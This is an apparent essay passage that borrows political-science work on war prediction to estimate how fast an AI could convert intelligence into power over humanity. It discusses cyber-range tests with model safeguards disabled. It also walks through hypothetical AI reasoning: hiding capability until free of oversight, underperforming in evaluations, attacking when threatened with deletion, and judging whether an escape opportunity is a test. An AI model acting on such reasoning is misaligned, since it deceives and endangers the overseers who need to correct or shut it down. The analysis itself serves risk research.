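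Both sides could agree that power decides conflicts and that intelligence helps to gain it. They disagree about how fast an AI could turn intelligence into power before people stopped it. The speed probably depends on the resource. An AI would need the help of thousands of people to build a chip factory, and many of them could refuse, but it might only need to steal a password to get more computing time.

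## Estimating the gap before any conflict

A forecast of who would win is most useful before the fighting starts, when people can still avoid the conflict or prepare for it, but at that point they have no results to learn from. Governments face this problem whenever they consider going to war, and political scientists have checked how well the information available beforehand predicts the outcome.

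### Counting a country's resources

The standard measure of national power comes from the Correlates of War project, a large collection of historical data on states and their conflicts. For each country and year, it records total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Researchers work out the country's share of the world total for each of these and average the six shares. If the averages for two countries are $s_A$ and $s_B$, A's capability ratio is

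$$\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

A country with an average share of 10% facing one with 5% has a ratio of 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with resources in place of fitted strengths, so the result isn't necessarily the country's chance of winning.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested that reading in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*. They used the ratio to predict the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, and it did barely better than random guessing. They then applied machine learning to the same underlying data, using the results of past disputes to determine how to combine the components. The resulting measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude.

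A score ten times as good as the capability ratio may still predict poorly, because the ratio is barely better than guessing. If the ratio removed 1% of the error in guessing, for example, the new score would still leave 90% of it. But the improvement does show that the six quantities contain more information than their simple average captures. Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the ratio with their score in 18 published analyses that had used the ratio to account for power. The analyses usually fitted better, including on data held back from the fitting.

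For a forecast about AI, Carroll and Kenkel's method matters more than their score, because the method depends on a record of past disputes. They learned better weights from the many disputes between states, but people and AIs have no comparable record. The standard formula would not help either. An AI has no population, army or steel industry, so its capability ratio would be close to zero however capable it was.

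### Weaker sides that won

Even a very large lead in resources doesn't guarantee a win. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because it might have commitments elsewhere, and studied the wars in which that side was still at least five times as strong. Its advantage was therefore at least ten to one before the halving.

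The stronger side won about 71% of these wars between 1800 and 1998. A formula like the capability ratio would give at least 91% for a tenfold advantage. A 71% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of only about 155 points. The weaker side did better over time, winning about 12% of the wars in the first half of the nineteenth century and 55% of those after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft's explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match up. A direct approach targets the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking or holding off its army. An indirect approach, such as guerrilla war, targets the enemy's will to continue. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used opposite approaches. As with the adversary that beat KataGo, the match-up could matter more than a large difference in ordinary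 strength.

This is some reason to doubt that a superhuman AI would surely win, but the comparison has a serious weakness. Guerrillas often win because the stronger country tires of a distant war and withdraws. The United States could lose in Vietnam and remain the most powerful country in the world. An AI fighting for its own survival might not tire at all or give up so easily.

The 29% is also not the chance that a randomly chosen weak country would beat a strong one, because a weak country with no hope usually gives in without a fight. The data therefore over-represent wars in which the weaker side had some reason to resist.

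### Why governments disagree about the odds

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two rational governments would ever fight. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better if they agreed beforehand on roughly the division they expected the war to produce.

Suppose that countries A and B are arguing over something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. A can then expect $p-c_A$ from a war, and B can expect $1-p-c_B$. Both prefer a peaceful settlement if it gives A a share $x$ such that

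$$p-c_A < x < p+c_B$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

But the two governments may disagree about $p$, because each has private information about its own forces and plans. If A thinks it has an 80% chance and B thinks A's chance is 50%, A won't accept less than 0.7 and B won't offer more than 0.6. In this model, optimism rules out a settlement when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the total cost of fighting (here the difference is 0.3 and the cost is 0.2).

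Fearon argues that the governments have an incentive to misrepresent what they know, which makes it hard to solve this problem by sharing information. If B made concessions whenever A claimed to be strong, A would claim it whether or not it was true, so B has little reason to believe the claim.

A could offer proof, but doing so might destroy the advantage. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian ministers, like most European observers, expected Russia to win easily, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russian estimate by explaining its plan, because Russia would then have prepared for it.

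In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argues that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and end when they come to agree. On this view, war is a very destructive way of measuring a gap that the two sides couldn't measure beforehand. If both could see that one was overwhelmingly stronger, the weaker side would probably give in, and there would be no battle to learn from.

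Lindley and Schildkraut suggest estimating how often governments misjudge their chances by counting how often the side that starts a war loses it. They assume that states start wars intending to win, so frequent losses would indicate frequent mistakes. But a government can intend to win without expecting to. One that attacked whenever its chances were even, as Japan's did in 1904, would lose about half its wars without misjudging anything.

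Erik Gartzke extends Fearon's argument in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). Suppose everyone can see that one country has twice as many tanks as its neighbour. The neighbour will offer more to avoid a war, so the tanks affect the terms of a settlement but not whether the two countries reach one. Whether a crisis becomes a war must therefore depend on something that at least one side can't see, and outside analysts usually can't see it either. Gartzke accepts that researchers can get better at predicting crises, but he thinks they will probably predict which crises become wars "little better than the naive predictions of random chance".

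Gartzke's claim is about whether a war starts, so it doesn't conflict with Carroll and Kenkel's success in predicting who wins. But it suggests that visible strength predicts the winner less reliably in wars that happen than it would in wars that could have happened, because both sides have already considered it when deciding whether to fight.

### How far the argument applies to an AI

Private information is at least as big a problem with an AI as with a foreign army. Governments can count an enemy's tanks from satellites, but nobody can list a trained network's skills by inspecting it. Even its developers often discover what it can do only after people start using it.

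A government in a dispute usually gains by appearing stronger than it is, because its opponent will then offer more. An AI that its developers could still retrain or switch off would probably gain by appearing weaker or less dangerous than it is, until it no longer needed their permission. States also hide weapons they want to use by surprise, but an AI in this position might have almost no reason to show its strength. Its observed performance would then be only a lower limit on what it can do.

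Bargaining is harder to apply to humanity and an AI. Fearon's two governments can each sign an agreement for a country, but nobody can sign for humanity. An AI might also lose little by fighting. If the losses from fighting in the earlier example were 0.1 for humanity and 0.01 for the AI, a difference of 0.11 between their estimates would be enough to rule out a settlement, compared with 0.2 before.

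Fearon also describes a cause of war that can arise even when both sides agree on the odds. A country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. An AI whose abilities were growing quickly would have the same problem. People might then start a conflict while they thought they were ahead, and an AI that expected this might act first. Knowing the exact size of the gap wouldn't prevent such a conflict, and could even affect when it started.

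When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier analysis with their better measure of power, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from the existing arrangements was also much more powerful. A very capable AI that owned nothing and had no legal rights would be an extreme case, if it wanted anything it didn't have. But the finding comes from states, which all want at least to keep their territory.

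People can run repeated trials with copies of an AI, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. This gives them an advantage that no government has over a foreign rival.

### A trial against a simulated company

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, ran trials of this kind in November 2026. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none that the designers knew of.

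| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the staff had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". They underestimated the next models even though they had designed the network and tested many earlier ones.

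The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Defenders could make a large difference. If each step of a 32-step attack had an independent 5% chance of alerting someone, the attacker would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time. An alert helps only if someone responds in time, though, and the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack could finish overnight before anyone responded.

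The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop them from helping with attacks. The AI Security Institute warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results therefore don't reflect what the models do in public use. Switching the safeguards off was still the right choice for estimating the capability gap, because safeguards limit what a model will do for its users, and a hostile AI might be one whose safeguards had failed.

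In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in the AI Security Institute's tests. Eight months later, two models had beaten a much better defended network in every attempt they finished.

A model can go from almost always failing to usually succeeding with a much smaller gain in skill. If an attack requires 32 steps to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete 72%. Counting completed steps therefore gives more warning than counting completed attacks. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, so observers could see models improving before any of them reached the end.

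### What an unbroken run of wins can prove

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra together won 23 completed runs and lost none. To see what such a record can show, let $q$ be the chance of losing any one run. The chance of $n$ wins in a row is then $(1-q)^n$. Statisticians commonly reject a value of $q$ if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

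Elo's formula turns this into the smallest lead that fits the record:

| Wins in a row | Highest chance of losing that fits | Smallest Elo lead that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 510 points behind |
| 5 | 45% | 30 |
| 12 | 22% | 220 |
| 23 | 12% | 340 |
| 30 | 10% | 390 |
| 300 | 1% | 800 |

After a single win, the winner could still be the much weaker side. It takes five wins in a row to rule out an even match. Thirty in a row would rule out a lead of less than about 390 points, which corresponds to a chance of losing of about 10%, but they would be equally consistent with a lead of 800 or 8,000 points. As with the unbeaten chess player, no number of wins puts an upper limit on the gap.

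Forecasters can get a single figure by combining the record with their prior beliefs. If one forecaster starts by considering every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after 23 straight wins they expect a 4% chance of losing the next run. A second forecaster starts with a 50% belief that the models can't lose on this network, but otherwise agrees with the first. After the same 23 wins, the second forecaster expects a 0.16% chance of losing. The first forecaster's estimate implies a gap of about 550 points, and the second's implies a gap of more than 1,100.

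Even the lower limit is less secure than it looks, because it pools runs from two different models as if they were one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins alone are consistent with a chance of losing as high as 22%. GPT-6 Astra's record also leaves out any run that didn't finish. If it had lost a twelfth run, the highest chance of losing consistent with its record would rise from 24% to 34%.

All 23 runs also took place on the same network. They show that these models can reliably beat Zero Energy, but they test only one well-defended network. By the first row of the table, one success can't rule out that most such networks would withstand these models. To learn about networks in general, the institute would have to build more of them, which takes much longer than reusing the same one.

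A record that includes losses as well as wins is more informative because it bounds the gap on both sides. Mythos Preview won 3 of its 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which gives a 95% interval for its success rate of about 7% to 65%. In rating points, that interval is very wide, running from about 460 behind The Last Ones to 110 ahead of it.

Mixed results are also available for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test called FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The last column below treats each group of challenges as a single opponent and calculates how far the newer model is ahead of the older one:

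| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Elo gap between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 410 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 150 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 200 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

Zero Energy alone is consistent with GPT-6 Astra having a lead of any size over its predecessor. FrontierCyber suggests a lead of a few hundred points, though a set of varied challenges isn't really equivalent to a single opponent. Both models also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people's idea of difficulty didn't match what was difficult for the models.

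A good early estimate would therefore come from contests that the AI sometimes loses. Testers can create these by adding defenders or giving the AI less time, much as chess players use handicaps. If an AI won half its attacks against a network with ten human defenders, testers would have a rough measure of its strength in terms of the number of defenders. They would have to make the contests harder as models improved, and a contest hard enough to be informative might eventually be too dangerous to run.

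Even then, breaking into a company's network might be only one step in a plan that also required persuading people, obtaining money and surviving a counterattack, and the hardest step could be one that nobody has tested.

### Evidence that outsiders don't get

The most capable AI at any moment is usually unavailable to the public. Constantin notes that the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its release, and published the results on 1 December. People who relied on public reports therefore learned the results weeks after a few others had.

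Developers are often unsure what their own models can do. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A developer can say this without knowing how likely the model is to have the capability. OpenAI later gave Astra the rating, and AISI said its own results supported the rating. But AISI's evidence came from one simulated network, and the definition refers to many real systems.

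Independent evaluators can sometimes see more. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

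That concern is reasonable, and it's close to Japan's problem in 1904. Anthropic couldn't prove its strength to the public without giving some of it away to competitors. The incentive to withhold information came from rivalry between companies rather than any wish to hide danger, but the public still couldn't check the conclusions. METR at least had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know that something important is missing.

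Full access wouldn't have settled the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Judging whether AI has crossed a threshold is much easier than judging the size of a gap, and experts with private data still couldn't do it with confidence.

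Models may also perform below their real ability when people test them, which would make every estimate from outside too low.

### Would the AI know?

An AI wouldn't automatically know its own strength. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% in games it was about to lose, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face misunderstood how their work would be graded. A superhuman AI would presumably make fewer such mistakes. But like human testers, it would still have difficulty learning from easy wins, and it might have fewer chances to run trials unnoticed.

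The AI would learn a great deal about people from the records they have left, but not about secret defences or anything they haven't yet invented or decided. It also couldn't learn from those records how quickly governments would cooperate in an emergency, because nobody knows that in advance.

People could try to influence the AI's estimate. Showing it strong defences might deter it, but would also help it plan around them. Hiding them would preserve surprise, but an AI that didn't know about them might attack because it thought it would win. Governments face the same choice about their weapons. Fearon's argument suggests that merely claiming to have strong defences wouldn't persuade the AI.

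Tests create another kind of uncertainty. An AI that saw an opportunity to escape couldn't be sure that the network was real, since people build simulated networks to test whether AIs will try to escape. If it thought it had an 80% chance of winning in the real world and a 50% chance of being in a test, its overall chance of success would be 40%. This could make it more cautious, as long as people could build tests that it couldn't recognise.

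It would be hard to work out the AI's estimate of its chance of winning from its behaviour. In Fearon's terms, it gains by fighting if $p-c$ is greater than $x$, where $p$ is its chance of winning, $c$ is the harm it would suffer from fighting, and $x$ is the value of carrying on as it is. Suppose $c$ is 0.1. If $x$ were 0.7, the AI would stay quiet even if it thought it had a 75% chance of winning. If it expected its developers to delete it, $x$ might be only 0.05, and it would attack if it thought its chance was above 15%. Neither peaceful behaviour nor an attack would therefore show whether the AI expects to win.

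There could also be many different AIs. Suppose 100 of them each have a 30% chance of winning a conflict, and their estimates of this chance scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On average, the most optimistic will put its chance at about 68%. If an AI attacks only when it thinks it will probably win, the first to attack is likely to be one that has badly overestimated itself. Copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes, so their estimates would scatter less, but they might all be too optimistic.

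Humanity would probably defeat such an AI, since its real chance of winning was only 30%. The victory could mislead people about the gap, because they would have fought the AI that was worst at judging its own strength. More careful AIs would also have watched how humanity won.
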